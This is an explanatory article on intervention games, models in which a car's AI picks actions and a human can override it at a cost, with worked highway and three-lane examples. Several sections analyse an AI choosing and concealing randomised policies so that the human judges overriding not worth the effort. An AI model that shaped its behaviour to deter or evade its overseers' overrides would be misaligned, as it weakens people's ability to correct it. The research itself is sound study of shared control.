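# Intervention games: shared control between an AI and a human who can override it at a cost

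## Shared control and the models used to study it

Some cars can drive themselves while a person sits behind the wheel, free to take over at any moment. The car's software and the person share control, since both can steer and brake. An intervention game is a mathematical model of this arrangement in which an AI chooses an action and a human may replace it with another at a cost. *Multi-View Decision Processes* (Dimitrakakis, Parkes and colleagues, 2017) introduced games of this form, with the self-driving car as the motivating example.

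An override, in which the human replaces the AI's action with another, can improve the result or make it worse, even when the human means well. A driver who takes the wheel may be correcting a mistake by the software, such as a misread road sign or a missed cyclist. But people tend to give rare events too much weight, as Dimitrakakis and colleagues point out, and a driver who overrates the risk of a crash may pull the car out of a lane in which it was doing well. In either case the override takes effort, because she must watch the road and then steer.

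### One driver

The mathematics starts with the Markov decision process, or MDP, which describes a single decision-maker acting step by step, such as the only driver of a car. At each step the car is in some state $s$, which might record its lane and the distance left to go. The driver picks an action $a$, and the car moves to a next state $s'$ that depends partly on chance. The driver's transition model, written $\mu(s' \mid s, a)$, gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. Each state also has a reward $\rho(s)$, a number for how good it is to be there. "Markov" means that these probabilities are assumed to depend only on the current state and action, so how the car got there makes no difference unless the state records it.

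A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing actions, with $\pi(a \mid s)$ the probability of picking action $a$ in state $s$. A pure policy always picks the same action in a given state, while a mixed policy picks at random with set probabilities. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less by multiplying a reward $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps ahead counts for about a third as much as an immediate one.

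Two quantities do most of the work from here on. The action value $Q$ is the total discounted reward a driver can expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy $\pi$ from then on:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \rho(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \mu(s' \mid s,a)\, V^{\pi}(s')$$

The value $V$ is what the driver can expect from a state before picking an action, so it averages the action values over the policy:

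$$V^{\pi}(s) = \sum_{a} \pi(a \mid s)\, Q^{\pi}(s,a)$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car on a highway has one choice left to make. The slow lane always gets it home, but late, for a reward of 6. The fast lane gets it home early, for a reward of 10, except that one trip in twenty ends in an accident, for a reward of −10. The highway itself carries no reward, and $\gamma = 0.9$. The trip ends after this choice, so the value of each end state is just its reward, and the fast lane comes out at

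$$Q(\text{highway}, \text{fast}) = 0 + 0.9 \times (0.95 \times 10 + 0.05 \times (-10)) = 8.1$$

The slow lane comes out at 0.9 × 6 = 5.4. A driver who tosses a coin between the lanes has a mixed policy, with the value

$$V(\text{highway}) = 0.5 \times 8.1 + 0.5 \times 5.4 = 6.75$$

The best policy is the pure policy of always taking the fast lane, which has a value of 8.1. For a longer trip, we can calculate the best values by working backwards from the end. If the car starts on a ramp one step before the highway, and the ramp gives no reward, the best value there is 0.9 × 8.1 = 7.29.

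### Two drivers who disagree

A person now joins the AI in the car. She has the same rewards and discount factor that the AI uses in planning, but she believes that one fast-lane trip in four ends in an accident. Under her model, the fast lane is worth 0.9 × (0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × (−10)) = 4.5, which is less than the 5.4 she expects from the slow lane. The fast lane is worth more under the AI's model, so the two disagree about which lane to take even though they have the same goals.

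An MDP has only one transition model, and a single $\mu$ cannot represent both the passenger's beliefs, which govern what she does, and the true odds, which govern what happens to the car. If the accident risk is set at 15%, halfway between her estimate and the true risk, the fast lane is worth 6.3 and a single driver with that model stays in it. The MDP therefore predicts that nobody will take the wheel, but the real passenger, who puts the risk at 25%, would like to. Using 25% instead captures her wishes, but the MDP then counts the move to the slow lane as a gain, when by the true odds it loses 2.7.

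Game theory has a model for several decision-makers, the Markov game or stochastic game, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in the early 1950s. With two players, both see the state and each picks an action. The transition model becomes $\mu(s' \mid s, a_1, a_2)$, where $a_1$ is the AI's action and $a_2$ the human's, and each player then receives a reward. In an ordinary Markov game the players may want different things, but they agree on $\mu$. Dimitrakakis and colleagues instead study a multi-view decision process, in which both players have the same reward but each has its own transition model, $\mu_1$ for the AI and $\mu_2$ for the human. They restrict the problem to cases where the AI's model is correct, which excludes those where, for example, the software has missed a cyclist.

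Any two-player Markov game, including one in which the players' interests conflict, can provably be converted into a multi-view decision process of manageable size, where the players share goals but may disagree about how the world works. At least mathematically, then, a disagreement about how the world works can do as much damage as a disagreement about goals.

### Best response and commitment

What will the human do? The standard assumption is that she plays a best response: the policy that is best by her own model, given the AI's policy. She can find one with the tools above. Once the AI fixes a policy $\pi_1$ that depends only on the present state, her side of the game is an MDP again, with the AI folded into the odds:

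$$\mu_2^{\pi_1}(s' \mid s, a_2) = \sum_{a_1} \pi_1(a_1 \mid s)\, \mu_2(s' \mid s, a_1, a_2)$$

In the highway example, suppose the effort of taking over reduces her payoff by 0.6. Moving to the slow lane herself is then worth 5.4 − 0.6 = 4.8 to her. Suppose also that she and the AI act at the same moment, as in the 2017 paper, so she knows the AI's policy but not which lane it is about to pick. Her choice depends on that policy as follows.

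| The AI's policy | Her estimate if she does nothing | Her estimate if she takes over | What she does | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always fast | 4.5 | 4.8 | Takes over | 4.8 |
| Always slow | 5.4 | 4.8 | Nothing | 5.4 |
| Fast half the time | 4.95 | 4.8 | Nothing | 6.75 |

The policy that was best for a lone driver is now the worst of the three because it provokes an override. The mixed policy does best because it chooses the slow lane often enough that taking over is not worth the effort to her, while still gaining part of the fast lane's advantage. Any chance of the fast lane below two-thirds keeps her from taking over. At exactly two-thirds she is indifferent, and Dimitrakakis and colleagues resolve such ties against the AI.

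Partners who share one reward may still need to randomize their choices, which can seem odd. A reviewer of *Multi-View Decision Processes* (2017) raised this point in the reports published by NIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, and explained that players with different views of the world are in effect playing a game with different payoffs. In the example, the coin toss is worth 6.75 under the AI's model and 4.95 under the human's.

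The mixed policy works only if the AI is bound to it. As long as the human doesn't take over, always taking the fast lane yields 8.1 instead of 6.75, so an AI free to change its policy would switch. A human who expected this would take over, and the pair would be back at 4.8. Commitment prevents the switch. The AI fixes its policy first, then the human learns what it is and responds. Economists call this a Stackelberg game, with the AI as leader and the human as follower.

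Software in a car is, in a sense, a policy fixed in advance, but few drivers know its probabilities, and fewer still work out a best response. Dimitrakakis and colleagues grant that the human may not be a planner. They present the best response as the endpoint of adaptation, in which a driver gets used to how her car behaves. The case for mixing in this example also depends on the driver having to decide before she sees the AI's choice. If she could see the car heading for the fast lane and still override it, she would do so every time, and the coin toss would be worth only 0.5 × 4.8 + 0.5 × 5.4 = 5.1, which is less than the AI gets by keeping to the slow lane.

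### Why not treat the human as part of the road?

An MDP can also treat the person as part of the car's environment, which takes much less computation. *A decision-theoretic representation of assistive interfaces* (Gori, Nioche and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the single-agent view of assistance. The AI records what result each action tends to lead to in each state, without distinguishing whether the road or the person was responsible. This is often good enough, and it is exact if her behaviour never changes.

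However, her behaviour changes when the AI's does. In the table, choosing "fast" on the highway leads to the slow lane if the AI's policy is always to take the fast lane, because she overrides, but it leads to the fast lane if the policy is to toss a coin. The odds of what follows an action in a given state therefore depend on the AI's policy, which an MDP does not allow. Statistics the AI gathered under one policy would mislead it as soon as it tried the other. More generally, Gori and colleagues note that when the user's policy shifts, the problem a learning algorithm is trying to solve changes, and the algorithm loses its guarantee of finding the best policy. They add that credit is hard to assign, because a user may have learned to anticipate an assistant's poor choices and hedge against them, so that the choices look good in the results. In a car, software that kept picking bad lanes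 could show an excellent safety record if an alert driver corrected it each time.

The modified-action MDP, which Langlois and Everitt introduced in 2021, is somewhere between the two approaches. It still has only one agent, but it separates the agent's decision from the action carried out. *Discovering Agents* (2022) describes the decision as affecting the next state only through a chance variable, which represents the decision after a human has possibly overridden it. The agent will in general do worse if it ignores what it knows about how overrides come about. This is enough for studying how an agent adapts to being overridden. But the human in this model is a chance variable, so she has no beliefs about the road that could be mistaken. A model has to include her as a player before it can be used to assess whether she had good reason to step in.

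### Where the idea came from

Park and van der Schaar (2011), in *The Theory of Intervention Games for Resource Sharing in Wireless Communications*, used the phrase "intervention game" before it was applied to shared control. They modeled a crowded wireless network whose selfish users each take more capacity than is good for the group. A manager announces a rule for a device that monitors the users and can interfere with their traffic, and the users then decide how much to send. If the device monitors perfectly and is strong enough, the threat of interference alone can restrain the users, so the device never has to act. The 2017 game has no selfish players, and the order of play is reversed. The AI, which may be overridden, commits first, and the human who can override it then responds.

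That game grew out of work on the "helper-agent problem". In *Multi-view Sequential Games*, a working paper posted in February 2017, Dimitrakakis, Jarboui and colleagues considered an AI that helps a person complete a task when the two disagree about the world. The disagreement might come from the person's biases and limited rationality, or from misaligned models of the reward. They reported that the AI could steer the person towards better outcomes even when her model was far from correct, and that the AI's beliefs about her model did not have to be accurate. Parkes and Haoqi Zhang had earlier studied a related problem, in which one agent influences another by changing the rewards it faces. The helper cannot change the person's rewards, so it can influence her only through its actions in their shared environment.

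The NIPS paper followed in December 2017. Most of it is general theory about how much two agents lose when their models differ, how much the better-informed agent can recover by committing to a policy, and how to compute that policy. Intervention games appear with the experiments, "as a way to construct example scenarios". They were practical because any MDP can serve as the basis for one. The authors could take a problem with a single decision-maker, add a human with a wrong model and a cost for overriding the AI, and measure how much the AI gained by knowing about her error. They did this for a highway and for a task of finding food and maintaining a shelter.

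The NIPS reviewers liked the problem more than the examples. One objected that a world of discrete states and actions is very distant from real driving, and another wanted far more experiments, possibly with real-world data. The first objection is fair for cars, since steering and braking are continuous and a driver may have less than a second to decide. It has less force against the paper's use of the games, which was to vary the human's error or the cost of overriding while holding the rest of the problem fixed.

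## Building the game from a single-agent problem

An intervention game is a multi-view decision process with two extra rules. Besides the shared reward and the two transition models, the process has a set of actions for each player ($A_1$ for the AI and $A_2$ for the human) and probabilities for the starting state. If $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the game lasts $T$ steps, then player $i$ expects the following payoff from a pair of policies:

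$$u_i(\pi_1, \pi_2) = \mathbb{E}_{\mu_i}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t-1} r_t\right]$$

The subscript on the expectation means that each player calculates it with their own transition model. Both players assign the same value to a finished trip. In the highway example, getting home early in the fast lane is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 to both of them, and they disagree only about how likely it is.

Nothing so far puts the human in charge. The two actions might count equally, as they do when two people carry a table. Dimitrakakis and colleagues therefore add two rules to define what they call a c-intervention game. One is that any human action other than the null action, written $a^0$, makes the AI's action irrelevant to the next state:

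$$\mu_1(s' \mid s, a_1, a_2) = \mu_1(s' \mid s, a_1', a_2) \quad \text{for all } a_1, a_1' \text{ and all } a_2 \neq a^0$$

The other is that both players' reward falls by $c(s) > 0$ whenever the human picks anything but the null action. The equation is written only for the AI's model, but the human's model has to satisfy it too. Otherwise, she could believe that the software still affected the steering after she took the wheel, and she would have to account for its policy even while overriding it.

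### The conversion

To convert an MDP into such a game, we keep its states and give the AI its actions. The human gets the same actions plus the null action. On the highway, the AI can pick "slow" or "fast" and the human can pick "slow", "fast" or nothing, which makes six combinations:

| The AI picks | Human does nothing | Human picks slow | Human picks fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Slow lane | Slow lane, minus $c$ | Fast lane, minus $c$ |
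| Fast | Fast lane | Slow lane, minus $c$ | Fast lane, minus $c$ |

The last two columns are the same in both rows, as the equation above requires. The players also incur the penalty for an override that changes nothing, such as when both pick the fast lane. A human who knew what the AI was about to do would never make such an override. But if the AI decides by tossing a coin, she may take over to choose the slow lane when the AI was about to choose it anyway.

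Next come the transition models. If $\mu_i'$ stands for player $i$'s beliefs about the original problem with one driver, that player's model of the game is

$$\mu_i(s' \mid s, a_1, a_2) = \begin{cases} \mu_i'(s' \mid s, a_1) & \text{if } a_2 = a^0 \\ \mu_i'(s' \mid s, a_2) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The 2017 paper leaves this formula to the reader. Çelikok, Oliehoek and Kaski (2022), in *Best-Response Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Bayes-adaptive POMDPs for Centaurs*, write out the same switching rule for a closely related game. (Their "centaur" is a human and an AI who act as a single decision-maker.)

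The original MDP has only one set of odds. Dimitrakakis and colleagues assign these to the AI because they assume it is right. Whoever builds the game must then choose how the human's odds are wrong. In the highway example, she overestimates the risk of an accident. If she had the same odds as the AI, the game would reduce to the original MDP. The AI would drive as a lone driver would, and the human would have no reason to override it.

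### Rescaling the reward

A multi-view decision process, as the 2017 paper defines it, has rewards that depend only on the state and lie between 0 and 1. The override cost breaks both conditions, because it depends on what the human does and can push the reward below zero. The authors deal with the first problem by writing the reward as $\rho(s, a)$, where $a$ is the pair of actions. To deal with the second, they find the lowest and highest rewards that can occur after the cost. If $\rho'$ is the reward in the original MDP, and $\mathbb{I}\{a_2 \neq a^0\}$ is 1 when the human overrides and 0 when she does not, these are

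$$r_{\min} = \min_{s,\, a_2} \left[\rho'(s) - c(s)\,\mathbb{I}\{a_2 \neq a^0\}\right]$$

$$r_{\max} = \max_{s,\, a_2} \left[\rho'(s) - c(s)\,\mathbb{I}\{a_2 \neq a^0\}\right]$$

and the reward in the game is

$$\rho(s, a) = \frac{\rho'(s) - c(s)\,\mathbb{I}\{a_2 \neq a^0\} - r_{\min}}{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}$$

Since overriding always costs something, $r_{\max}$ is just the highest reward in the original problem.

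Suppose the original rewards run from 0 to 1 and an override costs 0.15 in every state. The worst case is then an override in a state with no reward, so $r_{\min} = -0.15$, while $r_{\max} = 1$. The range has grown to 1.15, and everything shrinks in proportion:

| Original reward | Human's choice | After the cost | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Null action | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | Override | 0.85 | 0.87 |
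| 0 | Null action | 0 | 0.13 |
| 0 | Override | −0.15 | 0 |

An override now costs 0.15 / 1.15, or about 0.13. A state that was worth 0 is now also worth about 0.13 if the human does not override the AI.

It may not be obvious that this leaves the players' choices as they were. Let $U$ be the discounted sum of rewards before rescaling. The rescaled sum is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t-1}\, \frac{r_t - r_{\min}}{r_{\max} - r_{\min}} = \frac{U - K}{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}, \qquad K = r_{\min} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t-1}$$

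If every run lasts $T$ steps, $K$ is the same for all policies. With the numbers above, 100 steps and a discount factor of 0.95, it is about −2.98. Each policy's value therefore goes up by 2.98 and is then divided by 1.15, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) contains a short proof that neither adding a constant to all rewards nor multiplying them by a positive number changes the optimal policy. In a game, the argument has to work for each player separately, and it does because the human ranks her responses by her own model and the calculation holds under any model. Her best response to each AI policy therefore stays the same, as does the AI's ranking of its own policies given those responses.

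The fixed number of steps is essential. According to *Calculus on MDPs* (2022), an extra reward preserves the ordering of policies exactly when every policy earns the same total from it. If some trips are longer than others, a constant bonus at each step breaks this condition, and Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, point out that it can change which policy is best. Suppose a short route passes through one state with reward 0 to a destination worth 1, while a long route passes through ten such states to a destination worth 0.9. Without discounting, the short route earns 1 and the long route 0.9. After rescaling, each state along the way is worth 0.13, so the short route earns 1.13 and the long route 2.22. The 2017 simulations use a fixed horizon of 100 steps. Someone modeling trips of different lengths can also keep the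 horizon fixed by leaving the car parked, at an original reward of zero, until the time runs out.

The version of the paper that Dimitrakakis and colleagues submitted to NIPS had a simpler formula:

$$\rho(s, a) = \frac{\rho(s) + c\,\mathbb{I}\{a_2 \neq a^0\}}{1 + c}$$

One of the reviewers noticed that this formula fails to subtract the cost. Taken literally, it rewards the human for taking over. With $c = 0.15$, for example, a state with no reward is worth 0.13 if she overrides and 0 if she doesn't. The reviewer thought rewording would fix the problem. Changing "≠" to "=" would also fix it, because adding $c$ when she leaves the AI alone has the same effect on choices as subtracting $c$ when she overrides it. The formula then agrees with the published one whenever rewards run from 0 to 1 and the cost is the same in every state. The published formula also covers costs that vary from state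 to state.

### What the cost stands for

Dimitrakakis and colleagues describe the cost as the additional effort of intervening. In *Flip-Team*, a model of handovers between a human and an autonomous system, Banik and Hovakimyan (2026) include cognitive load, attention switching and the risk of the transition itself. The first two are effort that the driver always expends, but a clumsy handover only might put the car in a ditch. That risk would fit better in the transition models, where the two players could disagree about it, than in $c$, which is a fixed amount that both accept.

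For Çelikok and colleagues, the cost represents the human's incentive to delegate, which is presumably why she wanted a self-driving car in the first place. Without it, the AI may have nothing to do, because the human can take any action the AI can. She could follow her own favorite policy from start to finish, and under her model no policy would be better. On the highway, when the AI takes the fast lane with probability $q$, doing nothing is worth 5.4 − 0.9$q$ to her and moving to the slow lane herself is worth 5.4 − $c$. She leaves the AI alone if $q$ is below $c$/0.9. That limit is two-thirds at a cost of 0.6, as in the earlier example, and one-sixth at a cost of 0.15. At zero cost, she takes over if there is any chance of the fast lane, so the AI can keep control only by doing what she would have done.

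The cost can also matter when overriding takes no human effort. In *DESTA* (2021), a framework for keeping a learning system safe, one piece of software overrides another and incurs a cost $c$ each time, so it steps in only where doing so would appreciably reduce the expected safety violations. Here the designer sets $c$ to get fewer interventions.

When the cost does represent a person's effort, it is unclear how to express that effort in the same units as the rewards. A cost of 0.15 means that taking over once is as bad as losing 15% of the difference between the best and worst states for one step. Dimitrakakis and colleagues try a range of values. *MILE* (Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025), which presents a method for teaching robots from human interventions, tunes $c$ so that its simulated humans intervene less than 30% of the time. Neither approach measures how much effort a takeover requires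 from a real person.

Korkmaz and Bıyık's human also differs from the one in the 2017 game in that she is somewhat unpredictable. She doesn't always override when the gain exceeds the cost. Instead, the probability that she does is

$$P(\text{override}) = \Phi(\text{gain} - c)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and the gain is how much better her intended action is than what she expects from the robot. The units of reward matter for her. If the gain is 0.5 and the cost 0.15, she overrides 64% of the time, but if we divide both numbers by 1.15 she does so 62% of the time. The difference is small, but it shows that rescaling is harmless only for a human who reliably picks the best option by her own model.

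### One cost for both players

Only the human makes the effort of overriding, but the AI loses the same amount of reward because players in a multi-view decision process share a reward by definition. This is also a reasonable way to build an assistant that cares about the person's effort. Suppose only the human bore the cost in the highway example. If the AI always took the fast lane, she would still override it, but the result would be worth 5.4 to the AI, the same as if it had chosen the slow lane itself, so it would have no reason to spare her the effort. When both bear the full cost, the result of an override is worth only 4.8 to the AI.

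Çelikok and colleagues instead use separate costs for the human and the machine, and treat the machine's cost as part of its design. For a car, they suggest giving the software a penalty like the human's, to discourage it from forcing her to take control. For an aircraft, they suggest that the designer might instead reward the machine for safely triggering an override when the operator's attention is slipping. A shared cost rules this out because it makes every override a loss to the AI. But with separate costs, the players no longer have the same reward, so they no longer disagree only about how the world works.

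### Choosing without seeing the AI's action

The human in the 2017 game knows the AI's policy but has to act before she sees which action it picks. Korkmaz and Bıyık defend a similar assumption for robots, arguing that a robot cannot realistically check every action with a person, and that conveying an action without taking it is difficult and slow. In their example, a robot moves quickly towards a glass jar at the edge of a countertop, and the person steps in because she predicts that it will hit the jar. Her prediction can be wrong, whereas the human in the 2017 game knows the AI's exact probabilities. Çelikok and colleagues object that people can often see what a machine is about to do but rarely know its whole policy. In their version, the human sees the proposed action before she acts.

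How much this matters depends on the length of a step. In one of Banik and Hovakimyan's simulations, a car travels at 15 meters per second and each step lasts a tenth of a second. If the driver misses one bad action, the car travels a meter and a half before she can respond to its new position at the next step. In our highway example, one step settles the lane for the rest of the trip, so she can't correct a mistake later. The assumption is therefore much stronger for large, irreversible choices than for steering.

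### What the construction leaves out

In this game, an override always works immediately. A real driver may need a moment to find the wheel, or the car may be slow to release it. Banik and Hovakimyan represent this by letting an attempt succeed only with probability $p$. The human incurs the cost $c$ even if the attempt fails, so an attempt is worthwhile only if $p$ times the gain is at least $c$, or equivalently if the gain is at least $c/p$. Against an AI that always takes the fast lane, our driver expects to gain 5.4 − 4.5 = 0.9 by moving to the slow lane, at a cost of 0.6. She would attempt the override if it were certain to work, but not if it failed 40% of the time, because she would then need a gain of at least 1.

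The game's state also doesn't record who was driving, so a human who wants to steer for ten steps has to override ten times and incurs the override cost each time. That may be fair for the work of steering, but the human has to look up from a phone only once. In *Flip-Team*, the state includes who holds control, so a human who has taken over keeps the wheel until both sides agree to a handover. She incurs the takeover cost once, and any extra burden of driving is a separate cost at each step. Human and machine can also differ in skill, as in the lane-keeping simulation, where the human corrects the car's position more aggressively than the software does. After the conversion described above, though, an action has the same effect whoever takes it, so modeling a person who brakes better than the car, or who can do something the car can't, requires a different transition model.

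Many systems combine the two inputs instead of choosing between them. In the usual method, described in *Flip Co-op* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2025), the robot estimates the person's goal from her joystick or steering input, then takes a weighted average of her command and its own, with more weight on its own when the estimate is more certain. If she steers 10 degrees left, the software steers 2 degrees left and the weights are equal, the wheels turn 6 degrees left. The AI's action therefore still affects the steering while the human is acting, which breaks the first rule of an intervention game. This rule excludes a common design for steering, but no useful one for choosing between lanes, where an average makes no sense. Banik and Hovakimyan object that blending depends heavily on estimating the goal correctly and, in the later paper, that it requires constant input from the person.

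Fatigue is easier to add because the override cost can depend on the state. If the state includes a count of overrides, the cost can rise with each one, but a game of 100 steps could then need up to 101 copies of every original state. Changes in the human's beliefs are harder to add because $\mu_2$ stays the same throughout the game. For example, a passenger who puts the risk of a trip in the fast lane at 25% will still put it at 25% after a hundred safe trips.

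## When the human overrides, and whether it helps

The human decides whether to override using her own estimate of the odds, but the result depends on the true odds. We therefore have to do the same calculation twice, first with her model to predict whether she will take over, and then with the correct model to find the effect of her doing so.

### Two conditions

Consider a single decision, after which the trip ends. Let $\hat{Q}(a)$ be the value of action $a$ under the human's model and $Q(a)$ its value under the correct one. The AI picks action $a$ with probability $\pi(a)$. If the human does nothing, she expects the average of $\hat{Q}$ over the actions the AI might pick. If she overrides, she will choose the action $b$ that she values most, since every override costs the same, and she expects $\hat{Q}(b) - c$. She therefore overrides when

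$$\underbrace{\hat{Q}(b) - \sum_a \pi(a)\,\hat{Q}(a)}_{\text{perceived advantage}} > c$$

The override improves the result when the same difference, calculated with the correct model, is greater than the cost:

$$\underbrace{Q(b) - \sum_a \pi(a)\,Q(a)}_{\text{true advantage}} > c$$

The cost is the same in both conditions, so the human can be wrong about the road but not about her own effort.

Çelikok and colleagues prove a rule of the same form for their version of the game, where the human sees the proposed action first. Their human is "machine-optimistic", meaning she assumes the AI will agree with her from the next step onward. She overrides exactly when she values her own best policy above the proposed action by more than the expected cost. Any trip with several steps requires some assumption of this kind, because an action's value depends on who drives afterwards.

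### Four cases

Each condition can hold or fail, so there are four cases. They follow from the definitions alone, and Dimitrakakis and colleagues did not present them as a finding.

| | True advantage above $c$ | True advantage below $c$ |
|---|---|---|
| **Perceived advantage above $c$** | Helpful override | Harmful override |
| **Perceived advantage below $c$** | Missed override | Override rightly withheld |

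A harmful override can still put the car in a better lane. Suppose the driver thinks changing lanes is worth 4 when it is really worth 2, and the effort of taking over subtracts 3. She takes over expecting to benefit, but the effort outweighs the improvement, leaving her with a net loss of 1.

Research on how people use AI advice has similar categories. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. A missed override is a kind of over-reliance, and a harmful override is usually a kind of under-reliance. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) comes closest to the table above, with four outcomes for a person who makes a decision, sees the AI's advice, and then keeps her decision or changes it. Neither scheme accounts for effort, so the driver in the last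 example would count as having corrected a mistake under both.

If the human prefers the action the AI has picked, she has nothing to gain by overriding it, and the case counts as a correct decision not to override even if both are wrong. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) excludes such cases by defining reliance only where the human and the AI recommend different actions. These cases matter a lot in practice, because the human can correct only the AI's errors that she does not share.

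Both conditions concern expected values, so the outcome of a single trip cannot show whether an override was right. If a lane is safe on 49 trips out of 50, a driver who leaves it just before the one accident was lucky, unless she knew something about that trip that is not in the model. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) makes the same point about advice. It distinguishes grading people by whether the AI turned out to be correct from grading them by whether they deferred to it when it was expected to do better than they would. It objects to the first method because the grade then depends partly on chance.

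### Three lanes

Suppose a car can take any of three lanes to its destination, and rewards are not discounted. Faster lanes give higher rewards but have more accidents, and an accident has a reward of −10. The human overestimates every accident probability by a factor of 25, the error Dimitrakakis and colleagues used when they varied the override cost in their highway simulation. The other numbers are invented.

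| Lane | Reward if safe | True risk | True value | Risk by her estimate | Value by her estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 2% | 9.6 | 50% | 0 |
| Medium | 8 | 1% | 7.82 | 25% | 3.5 |
| Slow | 6 | 0% | 6 | 0% | 6 |

The fast lane's true value is 0.98 × 10 + 0.02 × (−10) = 9.6, but she estimates it as 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−10) = 0. She prefers the slow lane, which she thinks is better than the fast lane by 6 and the medium lane by 2.5. It is actually worse than them by 3.6 and 1.82, so any override she makes will be harmful.

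When overriding has a cost of 3, a naive AI proposes the fast lane because it expects the human to agree. She thinks the slow lane is better by 6, which exceeds the cost, so she moves the car there. The slow lane is actually worth 6, which leaves 3 after the cost of overriding. If she had done nothing, the result would have been 9.6. The override therefore loses 6.6, of which 3.6 comes from the worse lane and 3 from the effort of overriding.

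A human driving alone would have taken the slow lane with no override cost, for a value of 6. The naive AI is therefore worse than no AI, even though its model of the road is perfect. The 2017 simulations gave a similar result at low override costs.

An informed AI proposes the medium lane. The human still thinks the slow lane is better, but only by 2.5. Overriding would take an effort of 3, so she accepts the proposal. The result is 7.82.

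The AI can do slightly better by sometimes picking the fast lane. If it does so with probability $q$ and otherwise picks the medium lane, the perceived advantage of taking over is

$$6q + 2.5(1 - q) = 2.5 + 3.5q$$

This stays below 3 as long as $q$ is less than one-seventh. The policy's true value is 7.82 + 1.78$q$, or about 8.07 when $q$ is just under one-seventh. The same calculations at other costs give the following results.

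| Override cost | Naive AI | Human alone | Informed AI, pure policy | Informed AI, mixed policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 6.73 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 7.82 | 8.07 |
| 5 | 1 | 6 | 7.82 | 9.09 |
| 7 | 9.6 | 6 | 9.6 | 9.6 |

If overriding costs 1, she would override even the medium lane, so an informed AI with a pure policy has to settle for the slow one. With a mixed policy, it can pick the medium lane just under 40% of the time and the slow lane otherwise. She accepts a mix as long as its expected loss relative to her favorite lane, by her estimates, stays below the override cost $c$. She estimates that the medium lane loses 2.5, but it truly gains 1.82, or 0.73 per unit of estimated loss. The fast lane has an estimated loss of 6 and a true gain of 3.6, or 0.6 per unit. The AI therefore uses the medium lane first and adds the fast lane only when $c$ exceeds 2.5.

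Once the cost is above 6, she accepts the fast lane every time, and the AI no longer gains anything by knowing her beliefs. The naive AI does worst when the cost is almost high enough to deter her. Its result falls nearly to zero as the cost approaches 6, then jumps to 9.6 once the cost passes 6.

Çelikok and colleagues found a similar pattern in a simulated drive to a vegan restaurant. The shortest route goes past a doughnut shop, where the passenger gives in to temptation, takes the wheel, and later regrets it. A detour around the shop is two steps longer. At an override cost of 0.2 or less, she overrides the AI whenever they disagree, so it cannot keep her from the doughnuts. Between 0.21 and 0.4, she rejects the shortest route but accepts the detour, much as our driver puts up with the medium lane. Above 0.4, the AI can take the shortest route. She overrides because her preferences change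 near the shop, not because she has false beliefs about the road, but the cost affects her overrides in the same way.

### Why the human must not see the AI's choice

These mixed policies work only if the human cannot see which lane the AI has picked, as with the coin toss in the two-lane example. Suppose the cost is 3 and she can see the AI's pick. She then overrides the fast lane on one trip in seven and accepts the medium lane on the other six, for an average of (3 + 6 × 7.82) / 7 = 7.13. The AI would do better to propose the medium lane every time.

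Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, explains why this holds in general. Committing to a mixed policy is different from choosing at random which pure policy to commit to, because in the second case the follower sees the result of the draw before responding. The leader's expected payoff is then an average of the payoffs from the pure commitments, so it can't exceed the best of them. In his example, the best pure commitment gives the leader a payoff of 2. A nearly even mix gives 2.49, and the leader can get as close to 2.5 as it likes, but only if the follower doesn't see the draw before responding.

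Even when the choice is hidden, the best mix is fragile. If the AI picks the fast lane exactly one time in seven, doing nothing and overriding are both worth 3 to the human. A reviewer of the paper by Dimitrakakis and colleagues asked what a "worst-case best response" could be, since all best responses are by definition equally good. They are equally good for the human, but here one has a true value of 8.07 and the other 3. Since ties count against the AI, it has to pick the fast lane slightly less than one time in seven.

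Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026), in *Pure or Unstable*, prove that this fragility is typical. They assume the follower breaks ties in the leader's favor, and show that for almost all payoffs the leader's best commitment is either pure or "mixed and unstable". Unstable means the follower has another best response that would leave the leader worse off. They add that staying slightly away from the tie may not be enough, since a real follower may make small mistakes. In the three-lane example, suppose the AI believes the override cost is 3 when it is really 2.8. The human then overrides if the chance of the fast lane is more than 8.6%, so an AI that sets it just under one-seventh is overridden and gets 3.2. An AI that picked the fast lane 5% of the time would avoid the override and get 7.91.

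A few trips can also mislead the driver about the AI's probabilities. Suppose the AI takes the fast lane 14% of the time, just under the limit of one-seventh, and she goes by the last ten trips. There is a 42% chance that two or more of them were in the fast lane, a share above the limit, so she would override. Averaged over what she might have seen, the policy is worth about 5.95, slightly less than always taking the slow lane. *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* (2019) contains a game in which the leader's advantage from the ideal commitment disappears when the follower has to estimate it from a limited number of observations. In our example, at a cost of 3, mixing can add at most 0.25 to the value of always proposing the medium lane, while an unexpected override would lose nearly 5. Mixing hardly seems worth the risk unless the AI knows the human very well.

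### When the human is right

So far the AI has had the correct model. Suppose instead that the human does, so that half the trips in the fast lane and a quarter of those in the medium lane end in an accident. The AI still puts the risks at 2% and 1%. Since nobody's beliefs have changed, the AI proposes the same lanes as before and the human responds in the same way. Only the true values change, to 0 for the fast lane, 3.5 for the medium lane and 6 for the slow lane.

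At a cost of 3, the naive AI again proposes the fast lane, the human again moves to the slow lane, and the result is again 3, but it would have been 0 if she had done nothing. The same override that lost 6.6 when she was wrong now gains 3. An observer who saw only the lane changes could not tell the two situations apart.

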